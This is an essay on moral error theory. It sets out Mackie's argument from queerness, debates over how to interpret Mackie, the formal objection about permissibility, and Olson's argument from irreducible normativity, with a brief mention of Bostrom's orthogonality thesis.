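# Moral Error Theory, the Argument from Queerness, and the Orthogonality Thesis

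## What the moral error theory says

Moral error theory holds that moral judgments express beliefs, and that these beliefs are systematically untrue because the properties they ascribe do not exist. It is a position in metaethics, which studies what people are doing when they make moral judgments and whether anything makes those judgments true. J. L. Mackie named the theory in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), and Richard Joyce and Jonas Olson have since defended versions of it at book length.

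According to an error theorist, someone who judges that it is wrong to torture people for fun believes that torture has the property of being wrong. The error theorist thinks that nothing has that property and that the belief is therefore untrue. She may hate torture as much as anyone does, but she denies that it has a property of wrongness in addition to the pain it causes and the horror people feel at it.

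The error theorist rejects the judgment that torture for fun is wrong, but she also rejects rival judgments, such as that it is morally fine. Someone who simply thinks the first judgment is a bad opinion would hold one of those rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares the error theorist to an atheist. An atheist who hears "God loves you" replies that nothing in the world could make the sentence true, not that God is indifferent.

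Error theorists need cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express beliefs, which can be true or false. Noncognitivists deny this. A. J. Ayer, for example, held roughly that people who condemn something are merely voicing a feeling. He argued in 1936 that to say stealing money is wrong is to state nothing true or false, as if one had written "Stealing money!!" with exclamation marks that show disapproval. If Ayer was right, moral judgments cannot be mistaken, so there is no error to find.

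Joyce (2001), in *The Myth of Morality*, argues for cognitivism from the way people use moral sentences. They turn them into questions, call them true or mistaken, put them after "if" and draw conclusions from them. "Boo to stealing" cannot be used in these ways. Nobody can reason from "if boo to stealing, then boo to getting your brother to steal", a difficulty known as the Frege–Geach problem. Joyce also imagines a member of a hospital ethics committee who delivers her views as hurrahs and grunts. Her colleagues would be appalled, which is hard to explain if the grunts meant the same as the judgments. Noncognitivists have offered some ingenious answers. Simon Blackburn, for example, has tried to show that people who only express attitudes can still earn the right to talk of moral truth. But the surface evidence favours cognitivism, which error theorists share with most of their opponents.

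### Two premises and a conclusion

The usual argument for the theory has two premises, and the standard model for it is phlogiston. Chemists once believed that flammable bodies contain a substance of that name and give it off as they burn. They could point to any flame and say that phlogiston was escaping, and they agreed with one another about the cases. There was still no phlogiston. Selim Berker's lecture notes, *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), set the chemical argument beside the moral one, in nearly these words:

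| | Phlogiston | Moral values |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual claim | If phlogiston existed, all flammable bodies would store it and release it as they burned. | If moral values existed, they would have to be objectively prescriptive. |
| Ontological claim | There is nothing that all flammable bodies store and release in this way. | Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive. |
| Conclusion | Phlogiston does not exist. | Moral values do not exist. |

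Mackie used "objectively prescriptive" to describe something that would be part of the world and would also determine what agents should do. He thought such things too strange to believe in. For Olson, the strangeness lies in how a moral fact would have to count in favour of an action. An error theorist who denies that moral properties exist need not think them impossible, just as someone who denies that unicorns exist can accept that they might have existed.

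The conceptual claim is hard to test because people can be badly wrong about a thing that still exists. Many people once thought that whales were fish, and when they learned otherwise they did not conclude that there were no whales. With phlogiston, people did conclude that it did not exist, and Stahl, one of its champions, could not have saved it by replying that he had meant Lavoisier's oxygen all along. Joyce explains the difference with a thought experiment about translation. Suppose we meet a people who use the word "schmogiston" much as Stahl used "phlogiston" when talking about burning, but who deny that schmogiston comes out of things when they burn. If that denial is enough to stop us translating their word as "phlogiston", then release in burning is a non-negotiable part of the concept of phlogiston, and chemists who find that nothing is released have found that there is no phlogiston.

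Joyce himself says that this is not a decision procedure. It does clarify the error theorist's task, which is to show that authority over everyone is essential to the concept of wrongness, as being released in burning was essential to the concept of phlogiston. If people were merely mistaken in thinking wrongness has that authority, as they were in thinking whales were fish, wrongness could still exist without it.

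An opponent can attack either premise. Some philosophers agree that objective prescriptions would be bizarre but deny that ordinary moral talk involves them. Others think that moral talk does involve them but do not find them bizarre. Joyce points out that the error theorist can use each camp's arguments against the other, but she still has to prove both premises.

One can also resist the conclusion without saying which premise is false. Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, reports that T. M. Scanlon and Russ Shafer-Landau, among others, argue that our ordinary moral convictions are such strong evidence that we have grounds to reject any theory that denies them. Most people are more certain that torture for fun is wrong than they are of anything in metaphysics. The error theorist's best answer is to explain where this certainty comes from. If people would feel just as certain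 whether or not there were moral facts, their certainty is weak evidence for such facts. How weak depends on how good the explanation is, so the objection does not remove the need to examine the premises.

The argument in the table may not be Mackie's own, though it is the one later philosophers have defended and attacked under his name. In the passage that gave the theory its name, quoted in LibreTexts' *Cognitivist and Anti-Realist Theory One (Moral Error Theory)*, Mackie wrote that people who make moral judgments implicitly claim to point to something objectively prescriptive, and that "these claims are all false". Read strictly, he is calling the implicit claim false, and it takes a further step to conclude that the whole judgment is false too. Lossau, in *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms*, finds no unqualified endorsement of that step anywhere in Mackie's book, and Berker goes further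 in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*.

### Reasons, motives and facts

The authority at issue is that of a categorical reason, which an agent has regardless of what the agent wants. A hypothetical reason depends on the agent's wants. "Go to bed now," for example, normally applies only if you want to be rested. If you don't, and sleep would serve none of your other aims, you can ignore the advice, and it makes sense to withdraw it. "Don't murder children" applies whatever you want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, a man cannot escape this command by explaining that he enjoys murdering children and wants nothing that obedience would bring him.

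Some reasons depend on taking part in an institution rather than on what a person wants. A chess player has a reason to move her bishop diagonally even when she wants to move it straight ahead, but only because she is playing chess. Mackie had no objection to reasons of this kind. He denied that there are categorical reasons, which from here on means reasons that apply to people regardless of what they want and which institutions they take part in.

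Moral realists think that some moral judgments are true, and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes. A diamond is made of carbon whether or not anyone thinks so, but its price of $1000 would change if people valued it differently. For realists, the wrongness of torture is like the diamond's composition, in that torture would still be wrong if everyone approved of it. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but compare them to the price. The error theorist agrees with realists that people who call torture wrong mean that it is objectively wrong, but denies that there are any moral facts. Realists also disagree among themselves, since naturalists take moral facts to be natural facts of the sort that science could accommodate, and non-naturalists do not.

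Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgment is necessarily moved by it to some degree. Suppose a woman says that she ought to give money to famine relief, has the money, and feels no motivation to give. An internalist concludes that she did not really make the judgment, and was perhaps repeating what people around her say. An externalist sees no reason to doubt that she made the judgment without being moved by it. The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, is the view that beliefs alone never move an agent, because some desire is always needed. My belief that it is raining gets me to pick up an umbrella only if I want to stay dry.

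Cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are beliefs, is hard to reconcile with the views that beliefs never move anyone by themselves and that moral judgments necessarily move the people who make them. Noncognitivists have long counted this in their favour, since a feeling of disapproval is already the sort of state that moves people. Error theorists are cognitivists, so they have to reject or weaken one of the other two views. The simplest way is to say that moral judgments usually move people, because people usually have the right desires, but don't necessarily do so.

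Internalism is a claim about moral judgments, not moral facts, and a judgment can move a person even if no fact makes it true. If internalism is true, a man in a slave-owning society who sincerely thinks it wrong to help a runaway will feel some pull against helping, although no realist today would say that helping is wrong. An error theorist could therefore accept internalism without giving up any part of the error theory. A necessarily motivating fact would be much stranger, because any mind that recognised it would thereby be moved to act on it. Mackie gives two illustrations of what objective values would be like. Plato's Form of the Good is a necessarily motivating fact, because whoever knows the Good pursues it. The other illustration comes from Samuel Clarke, an eighteenth-century philosopher who held that some situations call for certain actions. This relation between a situation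 and an action is a demand, and the idea of a demand doesn't guarantee that whoever perceives it will be moved to act.

### If torture is not wrong, is it permitted?

The theory so far seems to have an ugly consequence. If "torture for fun is wrong" is false, then torture for fun is not wrong, and what is not wrong is permitted. Streumer and Wodak (2021), in *Why formal objections to the error theory fail*, lay the reasoning out with lying as their example. With torture it goes like this:

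1. It is false that torture for fun is impermissible. (So the error theorist says.)
2. For every proposition, either it or its negation holds. So torture for fun is not impermissible.
3. Every action is either permissible or impermissible.
4. So torture for fun is permissible.

The error theorist has a worse problem than bad publicity. Permissibility seems to be as much a moral property as impermissibility, so she has to call line 4 false as well, and then she has contradicted herself. Pigden (2007) argues more briefly, in *Nihilism, Nietzsche and the Doppelganger Problem*, that if a proposition is moral then so is its negation, and they cannot both be false.

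Most error theorists reject line 3. They reply that "torture is not wrong" means only that torture lacks a certain property, and an action can lack that property without having the opposite one. In ordinary conversation "that's not wrong" does suggest "so go ahead", but only because speakers assume that every action is one or the other. Streumer and Wodak support this reply with a comparison adapted from Joyce's discussion of the Polynesian notion of *tapu*, a pollution that spreads by contact and that people wash away with rituals. In their version, a community sorts all objects into the spiritually pure and the spiritually impure, and a visitor who believes in no such thing says that a certain house is not impure. By the reasoning above he has to agree that it is pure, but he does not have to. Another of their examples is that a stone is not mortal, yet nobody infers that it is immortal.

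I know of no good answer the objectors can give to the purity case, because any rule of logic that counts against the error theorist also counts against the visitor. The drawback for the error theorist is that logicians who study permission and obligation treat the two as interdefinable, as they do possibility and necessity, and she has to tell them that this is a substantive assumption about morality.

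Hamer (2026), in *Permissibility and Justifying Reasons in the Formal Objection to Moral Error Theory*, argues that line 3 can be kept because "permissible" has two senses. When people call killing in self-defence permissible, they mean that something justifies an act that would otherwise be forbidden, which Hamer calls strong permissibility. When they call pouring some coffee permissible, they mean only that there is no reason against it, which is weak permissibility. Likewise, an act is strongly impermissible if there is a reason against it, and weakly impermissible if nothing justifies it. Each strong notion is the negation of the opposite weak one. The error theorist can therefore say that torture is weakly permissible, as nothing forbids it, and also weakly impermissible, as nothing justifies it. Hamer's disagreement with Streumer and Wodak seems to me mostly about vocabulary, since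 all three agree that on the error theory there are no moral reasons against torture and none that entitle anyone to do it.

The remaining option is to say that the judgment is untrue without being false. "Jill stopped falling" and "Jill didn't stop falling" both take for granted that Jill was falling, so if she never fell, both contain the same mistake. Perl and Schroeder (2017), in *Attributing Error Without Taking a Stand*, propose that "wrong" works in this way, so that "torture is wrong" and "torture is not wrong" rest on the same false presupposition. The proposal's main attraction is that an error theorist who accepts it takes no side in any moral dispute. Streumer and Wodak object that moral sentences look more like "Barack Obama has supernatural powers", which ascribes a property that nothing has and whose negation seems simply true. The objection is strong, but it depends on a judgment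 about which sentences "torture is wrong" most resembles, and presuppositional error theorists have contested it.

Because of this dispute, careful statements of the theory use "untrue". According to a review of Olson's *Moral Error Theory* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he uses the term for judgments that are either false or neither true nor false. The theory's claim applies only to judgments that ascribe a moral property, so "Augustine believed that stealing pears was wrong" can be true.

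The error theorist denies that any fact gives everyone a reason to act, regardless of what they want. It is unclear whether the argument from queerness also rules out moral facts that would *move* every mind that knew them. It is also unclear whether the error theory makes the orthogonality thesis trivially true. This thesis is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If there are no moral facts, no mind can discover them and change its goals as a result, but the answer also depends on what else could prevent an intelligent mind from having an arbitrary goal.

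## Mackie's argument from queerness

Mackie first attacked objective values in "A Refutation of Morals" (1946). He made the case more carefully in the opening chapter of *Ethics* (1977) and returned to it in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), a study of arguments for God. According to *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, in 1946 he found moral disagreement a more convincing reason to reject objective values than their strangeness, but by 1977 he thought the reverse. He called the argument from their strangeness the argument from queerness, using "queer" in its old sense of "odd".

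### What an objective value would be

*Ethics* opens with the sentence "There are no objective values". An objective value, in Mackie's sense, would have to be part of the fabric of the world. If everyone valued kindness, he would call it an intersubjective value, because their agreement would be a fact about people and would not show that they were right. Consistency does not make values objective either. Someone may prescribe the same conduct for everyone in similar circumstances, even where they would lose by it, and still recognise that the prescribing is only something they do.

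The issue is also separate from the question of what moral sentences mean. If "this action is right" just meant "I approve of this action", the sentence would often be true, but it would describe only the speaker's approval. Mackie thought that the main line of European moral philosophers had believed in objectively prescriptive values, which is a much more demanding view. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick held that what ought to be is an object of knowledge and the same for all minds, and he called happiness "an end absolutely prescribed by reason". Immanuel Kant held that pure reason can direct action by itself, though he did not claim to be able to explain how.

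Mackie's most vivid illustration is Plato's Form of the Good. Plato's Forms are eternal and exist outside any mind, and in the *Republic* the future rulers need many years of difficult study to know them. Plato thinks these philosopher-kings can be trusted with unchecked power because knowing the Good ensures that they will know what to do and will do it, despite any contrary inclination. In Mackie's words, the Good gives whoever knows it "both a direction and an overriding motive". People would pursue it because the end has "to-be-pursuedness somehow built into it", whether or not human beings happened to want that sort of thing.

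His other illustration is Samuel Clarke's idea that actions can be necessarily fitting in certain situations. On this view, when a traveller finds an injured man by the road, the situation contains a demand for help, whether or not the traveller notices it. Mackie does not choose between the two illustrations, so philosophers still argue about whether the strange thing is a fact that moves people or a fact that makes demands on them.

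Mackie found the idea of moral authority hard to put into words. In one passage he compares a demand for payment to an invisible hook that fishes for the money, and an obligation to an invisible cord that ties a person down. Joyce suspects that the difficulty comes from the notion itself and not from Mackie's prose. If the notion ultimately makes no sense, nobody could describe it plainly without losing what people ordinarily find in it.

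### The metaphysical strand

Mackie does not number his steps. The metaphysical part of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who make moral judgments ordinarily claim, among other things, to be pointing to something objectively prescriptive.
2. Anything objectively prescriptive would have a requirement built into it, which would hold whatever anyone wanted and whatever practices anyone had joined.
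3. Nothing else we know of is like this. Objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe".
4. We can explain why people believe in objective values without supposing that there are any.
5. So it is more reasonable to deny that there are objective values than to go on believing in them.

Step 3 cannot support the conclusion alone. Physicists have accepted very strange things because they could not explain their experiments without them, and a realist might say that objective values are another. Mackie therefore needs step 4. He thinks it "less paradoxical to reject than to retain" the common belief in objective values, provided that we can explain how the belief arose and why it is so resistant to criticism. Because his conclusion depends on what else we have found in the world, *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* classes the argument as a posteriori,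 meaning that it relies on experience. Mackie calls the assertion that objective values exist "not meaningless but false", and does not say that they are a contradiction in terms.

Secular Frontier's *J.L. Mackie’s Argument from Queerness against Objective Values* (2014) objects to step 3. Mackie assumes that objective values would have to be non-natural, but he gives ethical naturalists, who think that moral facts are ordinary natural facts, no reason to accept this. Even non-natural values need not trouble someone who believes that nothing outside nature acts on nature, because such values might cause nothing. The objection succeeds if the strangeness consists in being non-natural. But numbers may be non-natural too, and a wrong act would be strange in a way that numbers are not, because it would contain a requirement that nobody had imposed. A naturalist has to show either that some natural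 facts contain such requirements or that wrongness does not involve one, and the second reply is an attack on step 1.

### The strand about knowledge

Mackie adds that we could not know about objective values in any ordinary way. This part of the argument can also be set out in steps:

1. If anyone knows that an action is objectively wrong, that person is somehow aware of an objective prescription.
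2. Our ordinary ways of finding things out do not make us aware of objective prescriptions.
3. So we would need "some special faculty of moral perception or intuition", unlike the ways in which we know everything else.
4. We have no good reason to think that we have such a faculty.
5. So we have no good reason to think that anyone knows of any objective prescription.

Joyce points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this strand depends on the metaphysical one. If an action were wrong simply because it caused needless pain, and wrongness were nothing more than that, we could find out that an action was wrong by watching what happened to the people it affected, and step 2 would be false. We need a peculiar faculty only if wrongness is a peculiar property, and the metaphysical strand is meant to establish that it is. The conclusion about knowledge is also weaker than the metaphysical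 one, since there might be values that nobody could know about.

Mathematics raises a difficulty for the strand about knowledge, because people know a great deal of arithmetic even though nobody sees or touches a number. Mackie takes the comparison seriously. He replies that philosophers must show how an empiricist, who thinks that knowledge comes from experience, can account for mathematical knowledge, and he is confident that they can. If they can't, this strand would count against arithmetic as well as ethics, which few people would accept. The metaphysical strand would survive, because it concerns the oddness of values that make demands.

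### Disagreement and the link with natural facts

Moral codes vary enormously, and moral disputes are often very hard to settle. Mackie's argument from relativity concerns the best explanation of this. Taking monogamy as his example, he thinks it far more likely that people approve of monogamy because they already live monogamously than that monogamous societies have perceived an objective truth about marriage that others have missed. Philosophy Level's *Mackie’s Argument from Relativity* quotes his contrast between the view that moral codes "reflect ways of life" and the view that they express perceptions of objective values, "most of them seriously inadequate and badly distorted".

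Some opponents of the argument from relativity reply that people disagree less than they seem to, because they apply the same basic principles in different circumstances. Others accept that the disagreement is deep but dispute Mackie's explanation of it. The first reply could weaken the argument considerably, but it would not show that objective values exist, because even universal agreement would establish only what Mackie calls intersubjective values.

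Mackie also asks how an action's moral features are connected to its natural ones. People say that an act was wrong because it was deliberately cruel. They don't seem to mean merely that wrongness and cruelty occur together, or that "wrong" is another word for "cruel", and it is unclear what else the "because" stands for. If wrongness is something over and above the cruelty, the realist has to believe in both the wrongness and a link that attaches it to cruel acts, and must explain how anyone could know about that link. This point fits best in the metaphysical strand, since it adds to the strange things the realist has to believe in.

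### Requirements inside institutions

Mackie accepts institutional reasons well beyond games such as chess. If a stranger is writhing in agony and a bystander could relieve the pain, he thinks it "would be natural" to call the stranger's suffering a reason to help, even if the bystander has no wish to. But he thinks the suffering counts as a reason only because of an institution, by which he means a social practice whose members follow certain rules, press one another to follow them and condemn those who don't. His examples include promising and, more surprisingly, the ways we think of a person as the same person over time. Presumably even a young man's reason to save for his old age depends partly on a shared practice of treating him and the old man as the same person.

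The requirements of an institution "are constituted by human thought, behaviour, feelings, and attitudes", so they are not queer. Moberger (2017), in *Not Just Errors*, points to Mackie's distinction between describing an institution from outside and speaking within it. An anthropologist can report that a community's morality forbids stealing without taking a side. A member of the community who says "stealing is wrong" may be stating the same fact, but he also endorses the rule and helps keep up the pressure on everyone else to follow it.

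Mackie uses the distinction against John Searle, who argued in 1964 that an "ought" can follow from plain facts. In Searle's example, a man who says the words of a promise to pay five dollars has promised, and so he ought to pay. Mackie replies that this "ought" can be taken in two ways. From outside the practice of promising, it means only that the practice requires him to pay, which is a fact about the practice. From inside, it does tell him to pay, but only because whoever asserts it has already endorsed the practice, and the original facts don't oblige anyone to endorse it.

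Judges at sheepdog trials and people who grade apples can likewise be right or wrong, given the agreed standards. Mackie objects to the further idea of "requirements which simply are there, in the nature of things". Someone who says that anyone has a reason to relieve suffering may be right if he is speaking from within a practice of helping, but he makes the error Mackie describes if he means that the reason would exist even if there had never been such a practice.

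Mackie says that nobody is "logically committed" to supporting an institution. On his view, a man who takes no part in promising and doesn't care about other people's pain need not have overlooked any fact or made any mistake in reasoning. We can condemn him and lock him up, but we would be applying our own requirements to him, because there are no objective ones.

### Why people believe in objective values

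The explanation Mackie promised in step 4 starts from David Hume's remark that the mind tends to spread itself on external objects. On Moral Apologetics' summary, we call what satisfies our wants good, then reverse the dependence and suppose that we want the thing because it is good. In the same way, someone revolted by cruelty comes to regard their revulsion as a response to something in the cruelty itself, beyond the pain it causes.

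Mackie also thinks that our experience of institutions encourages the mistake. People grow up with an institution's requirements and rarely think about who imposes them. They can easily go from "we require this of one another" to "this is required", and then to believing that the nature of things requires it. Joyce stresses that people who believe in a requirement that transcends all institutions are mistaken even if they acquired the belief through an institution.

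It is also useful to believe that moral requirements are objective. Mackie thinks that people care mostly about their own ends and that the main function of morality is to counteract their limited sympathies. A demand that seems to come from the world itself has much more force than "I would rather you didn't" with people who don't share the speaker's concerns. This fits his observation that people objectify aesthetic values less strongly than moral ones, since they can usually put up with a neighbour's bad taste.

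Such an explanation doesn't show that the belief in objective values is false, because a belief can have a psychological cause and still be true. Some error theorists have gone further and argued that moral convictions lose all credibility once we can explain them without assuming that they are true. Moberger doubts this because he thinks the principle would also discredit belief in the principle itself, since we can surely explain why philosophers hold it without assuming that it is true. He accepts, however, that a successful explanation removes one possible reason for trusting our moral convictions, namely that we have them because they are true. Mackie needs little more than this, because he relies on the strangeness of objective values to make us doubt them, and on the explanation to answer people who feel that such a widespread belief must have some basis in fact.

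### Would God make objective prescriptions intelligible?

In *Ethics* Mackie compares his view with Elizabeth Anscombe's 1958 claim that talk of moral obligation makes little sense outside a system of divine law. People once believed that a lawgiver existed independently of them and had issued commands with authority over everyone. The idea of an objective command outlasted that belief. Mackie allows that if God required human beings to live in the way that suits their nature, there would be "commands issued by an identifiable authority", with nothing mysterious about them.

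*The Miracle of Theism* contains an argument for God's existence based on the oddness of moral properties. Mackie calls them "so odd a cluster of properties and relations" that we should hardly expect them to exist unless an omnipotent god had made them. The existence of objective values would therefore be evidence that there is a god. Mackie did not accept the conclusion, because he did not think there were any objective values. Theists who believe there are, including J. P. Moreland and Paul Copan, have defended versions of the argument. Secular Frontier replies that non-natural values which cause nothing are no less likely in a world without God, so their existence would not be evidence for God.

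A theist using the argument must first establish that there are objective values, and Mackie thinks our convictions about how to act cannot settle what the facts are. He compares someone who tries to prove God's existence from such convictions to a general who holds three beliefs. If the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength, the army must withdraw or be wiped out. The army must not be wiped out. It must not withdraw, because that would let down its allies. It would be absurd for the general to conclude from these beliefs alone that the enemy is not advancing in overwhelming strength. He has to find out where the enemy is and then decide what to do.

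Other remarks by Mackie make it doubtful that God could help at all. He writes in *Ethics* that someone who has the concept of objective moral value supposes there are requirements that no person makes, "even God". Moberger concludes that divine commands would not be enough for objective prescriptions as Mackie understands them. In 1982 Mackie adds that God can make an action obligatory by commanding it only if we are already obliged to obey God. That earlier obligation cannot come from a command, because we would then need another obligation to obey that command. It would therefore have to be a requirement of the kind Mackie finds queer.

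These remarks are consistent if God is supposed to create objective values rather than command people to respect them. Mackie writes of a universal spirit that injects the quality of being to-be-done into reality. The requirement would then be a feature that God had put in the action, and it would hold without anybody commanding it. But this explains only where the requirement came from, not what it is for an action to have a requirement in it, so Mackie's difficulty remains even if God created the universe.

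### What did Mackie himself believe?

Philosophers have usually taken Mackie to hold that anyone who makes a moral judgment claims to point to something objectively prescriptive, and that a judgment without this claim would not be a moral one. Michael Smith, Joyce, Shafer-Landau, Finlay and Olson read him this way, as does Kalf (2018) in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*. On this reading no action is right or wrong. Yet Mackie spends the second part of *Ethics* arguing for views about right and wrong, and Gilbert Harman joked that it was as if Mackie had proved that God does not exist and then asked whether He was wise and loving.

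Berker argues in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* that there is no contradiction, because Mackie never denied that there are moral values. By Berker's count, Mackie states the chapter's main thesis forty-six times as the claim that there are no objective values, fourteen times as the claim that there are no objective *moral* values, and never as the claim that there are no moral values. Mackie also writes that "moral values are not objective", which suggests that there are some. He calls his position "moral subjectivism", an odd name for the view that nothing is right or wrong. He says that his position follows from the theory that "this action is right" means "I approve of this action", but on that theory many actions would be right. Berker concludes that for Mackie moral values exist and depend on human concerns, and that people are wrong only in believing that they are objective. In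 1982 Mackie described his own account as "an adequate reply to nihilism about value".

The standard reading also has some support in the text. Mackie calls himself a moral sceptic and asks whether his view means that "all affirmative first order judgments are false". He defers the question to a later chapter and never quite answers it, though he does say there that morality is "not to be discovered but to be made". Berker admits that the label "moral sceptic" is puzzling on his interpretation, and notes that Mackie dropped it after 1977. It is also hard to see, on this interpretation, how the judgment that stealing is wrong can be true if a false claim about objectivity is built into it. Berker replies that Mackie distinguished what a word conventionally means from what the thing it refers to is really like, so wrongness could be like whales, which people once took for fish.

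Moberger defends an intermediate position, on which Mackie found error in most moral judgments but not all. He relies on Mackie's wording. Mackie says that "many moral judgements" contain a categorical element, and that "most people" who make them claim to point to something objectively prescriptive. People make the remaining judgments purely within an institution. They state what the institution requires and express support for it, which does not require objective values. Moberger thinks this protects Mackie against the objection from our strongest moral convictions, because Mackie can agree that it is wrong to pour petrol over a cat and set it alight for fun.

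The protection is only partial. Mackie says that the claim to objectivity and the support for an institution do not normally occur apart, and Moberger takes him to mean that most actual moral judgments combine them. Those combined judgments are still false, so most people's conviction about the cat is false as they hold it, and Mackie can agree only with a version that drops the claim to objectivity. Moberger also admits that "many" and "most" might reflect ordinary caution.

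Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, extends Moberger's interpretation and calls it "conceptual pruning". He compares moral words with "lucky". Gamblers sometimes use it for a quality that makes a person likely to win the next hand, which nobody has. People also use it for someone who has done better than anyone could reasonably have predicted, as many people have. We can drop the first use and keep the second without inventing a new meaning. Ridge thinks Mackie recommended the same treatment for "wrong", and he cites a footnote in *Problems from Locke* (1976) where Mackie says that ethics needs a conceptual reform.

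He uses this against two attempts to rescue the standard reading. Joyce has suggested, citing the phrase "useful fiction" on the last page of *Ethics*, that Mackie wanted us to keep making moral claims as a kind of make-believe. Ridge and Berker reply that the fiction in that sentence is "the objectification of moral values", and that Mackie then disputes that exposing it would be dangerous. Olson thinks that Mackie wanted us to keep our moral beliefs in daily life while rejecting them when we do philosophy. But Mackie wrote that we are more likely to get the benefits of morality without its disadvantages if we "see through its claim to absolute or objective authority", which is hard to reconcile with continuing to rely on that claim.

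Berker and Moberger disagree about whether Mackie thought that moral judgments partly express attitudes. Berker finds this view in the 1946 article but not in the book, whereas Moberger's account of the harmless judgments depends on it. Lossau reads Mackie as deliberately leaving open what moral terms mean, while sympathising with the stronger error theory. This would explain why each side can find sentences that support its reading.

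The case against the standard reading seems strong, mainly because of what Mackie wrote about his own view after 1977. The argument from queerness is the same on all of these readings, because Mackie denies on each of them that anything is objectively prescriptive. The readings differ over whether an action could be wrong in some other way. Error theorists say it could not, but Mackie gives them little support. He says that a claim to objectivity is part of what moral words ordinarily mean, but he does not argue that nothing could be wrong without it.

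## Olson's argument from irreducible normativity

Mackie listed several odd things about objective values without saying which mattered most. In *Moral Error Theory: History, Critique, Defence* (2014), Jonas Olson sorts them into four arguments, concerning supervenience, knowledge, motivation and irreducible normativity, and he thinks that only the last works. That argument matters a lot to error theorists if Moberger (2018), in *The Queerness of Objective Values*, is right to suggest that the argument from queerness is the only serious threat to moral realism.

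Olson aims his arguments at non-naturalists such as G. E. Moore. He thinks they describe ordinary moral thought correctly but wrongly believe that the world contains what such thought requires.

### The arguments he sets aside

Moral properties are said to supervene on natural ones, which means that two actions cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If one lie is wrong and another isn't, perhaps only one of them harmed somebody. Suppose, as utilitarians claim, that an action is right if and only if it maximises happiness. No action could then have one of these properties without the other, yet non-naturalists hold that the two are distinct. This conflicts with Hume's Dictum, which rules out necessary connections between distinct things and so implies that properties that necessarily go together are the same property.

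Olson thinks error theorists should not rely on Hume's Dictum, because it is controversial and applies far beyond ethics, so the error theory would depend on a general dispute in metaphysics. Tristram McPherson has suggested a version of the argument without the Dictum, on which a necessary connection that nobody can explain counts against a view even if such connections are possible. Olson replies on the non-naturalist's behalf that moral principles explain the connection. For example, if maximising happiness is the one thing that makes actions right, that explains why right actions always maximise happiness. One might object that this only restates the connection, and Olson allows that non-naturalists may have to treat such a principle as a basic fact. But he thinks people troubled by this basic fact are really troubled by non-natural facts in general, and that supervenience adds nothing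 to their objection.

Mackie also complained that we would need a special faculty to know about objective values. Olson treats this as a worry about synthetic a priori knowledge, which is knowledge of substantive truths reached by thinking rather than observation. Other subjects besides ethics would be in trouble without such knowledge. For example, a philosopher who concludes that there are no abstract objects hasn't learned this by observation. Morton and Sampson (2014), in *Parsimony and the Argument from Queerness*, add that Olson also rejects the argument because its conclusion concerns only what we can know.

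The argument from motivation starts from the claim that if there were moral facts, anyone who knew one would be guaranteed to be motivated by it. Olson reconstructs the argument as charitably as he can and still rejects it, because even his best version depends on that guarantee. According to Morton and Sampson, he thinks the argument presupposes an implausibly strong form of motivational internalism, which few non-naturalists accept. A non-naturalist who is also an externalist can reject the assumption.

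### The favouring relation

Olson's own argument has five steps:

1. If there are moral facts, then some facts count in favour of certain actions, and this favouring is irreducibly normative.
2. Relations of irreducibly normative favouring are queer.
3. So if there are moral facts, there are queer relations.
4. If moral facts bring queer relations with them, moral facts are queer.
5. So moral facts are queer.

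Suppose Nadia thinks of a joke about her colleague Tom's stammer, and telling it would hurt him. Most people would say that this fact counts in favour of keeping quiet. The difficulty concerns the relation between the fact and the action, which Olson calls the reason relation. Neither the fact nor the action is itself mysterious. Olson makes the same point in *The Metaphysics of Reasons* about a headache, which is a reason for someone else to offer an aspirin.

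Often we can explain what this relation consists in.

| Fact | Action it favours | What the favouring consists in |
|---|---|---|
| The joke would make Tom dislike Nadia. | Keeping quiet | Nadia wants Tom to like her, and keeping quiet serves that desire. |
| Nadia's king is in check. | Getting it out of check | The rules of chess require it. |
| The joke is about a member of Nadia's staff. | Keeping quiet | Nadia's job includes protecting her staff from ridicule. |
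| The joke would hurt Tom. | Keeping quiet | Nothing further |

Nadia can lose each of the reasons in the first three rows, by no longer caring what Tom thinks of her, giving up the chess game or resigning. These reasons reduce to something else, because we can say what the favouring amounts to without using words like "reason" or "ought". If the hurt itself is a moral reason, it still counts in favour of keeping quiet after she has resigned, stopped playing chess and lost all interest in Tom. Saying that people ought not to hurt one another doesn't explain this, because "ought" needs explaining as much as "counts in favour of" does. For Olson, a favouring relation is irreducibly normative when it does not consist in serving a desire, complying with some set of norms or fulfilling a role.

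Non-naturalists can accept that many reasons depend on minds. Tom's distress is a state of his mind, and the fact that a rule of etiquette prevails in a society may be a reason to follow it. Olson explains that, on their view, whether such a fact is a reason doesn't depend on minds. So even if everybody in Nadia's office thought Tom's feelings didn't matter, his distress would still be a reason not to tell the joke.

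Everybody finds "reason" hard to define. T. M. Scanlon wrote that a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of something, and that the only answer to how it counts in favour seems to be that it provides a reason. Derek Parfit said much the same. An error theorist can accept this, since a perfectly good concept may apply to nothing. Olson objects to what the world would have to contain for the concept to apply.

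Olson calls queer facts "ontologically suspicious", meaning that we should be wary of supposing that they exist. He does not mean simply that they fall outside nature as scientists describe it. In *The Metaphysics of Reasons* he points out that a theist might think reasons depend on God's will, and might find it queer for anything to be a reason independently of every mind, human or divine. Defining "queer" as "non-natural" would also make the argument persuasive only to people who already believe that everything is natural.

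Mark Platts objected to Mackie that neutrinos, aardvarks and impressionist paintings are queer too, yet they exist. Olson replies that these things may seem strange until we see how they fit into the natural order, and that they help explain what we observe. This is a good answer to Platts, but it suggests that explanation may now be the real test. If aardvarks are acceptable because they explain our observations, moral facts may be objectionable because they explain nothing, however strange or familiar they seem.

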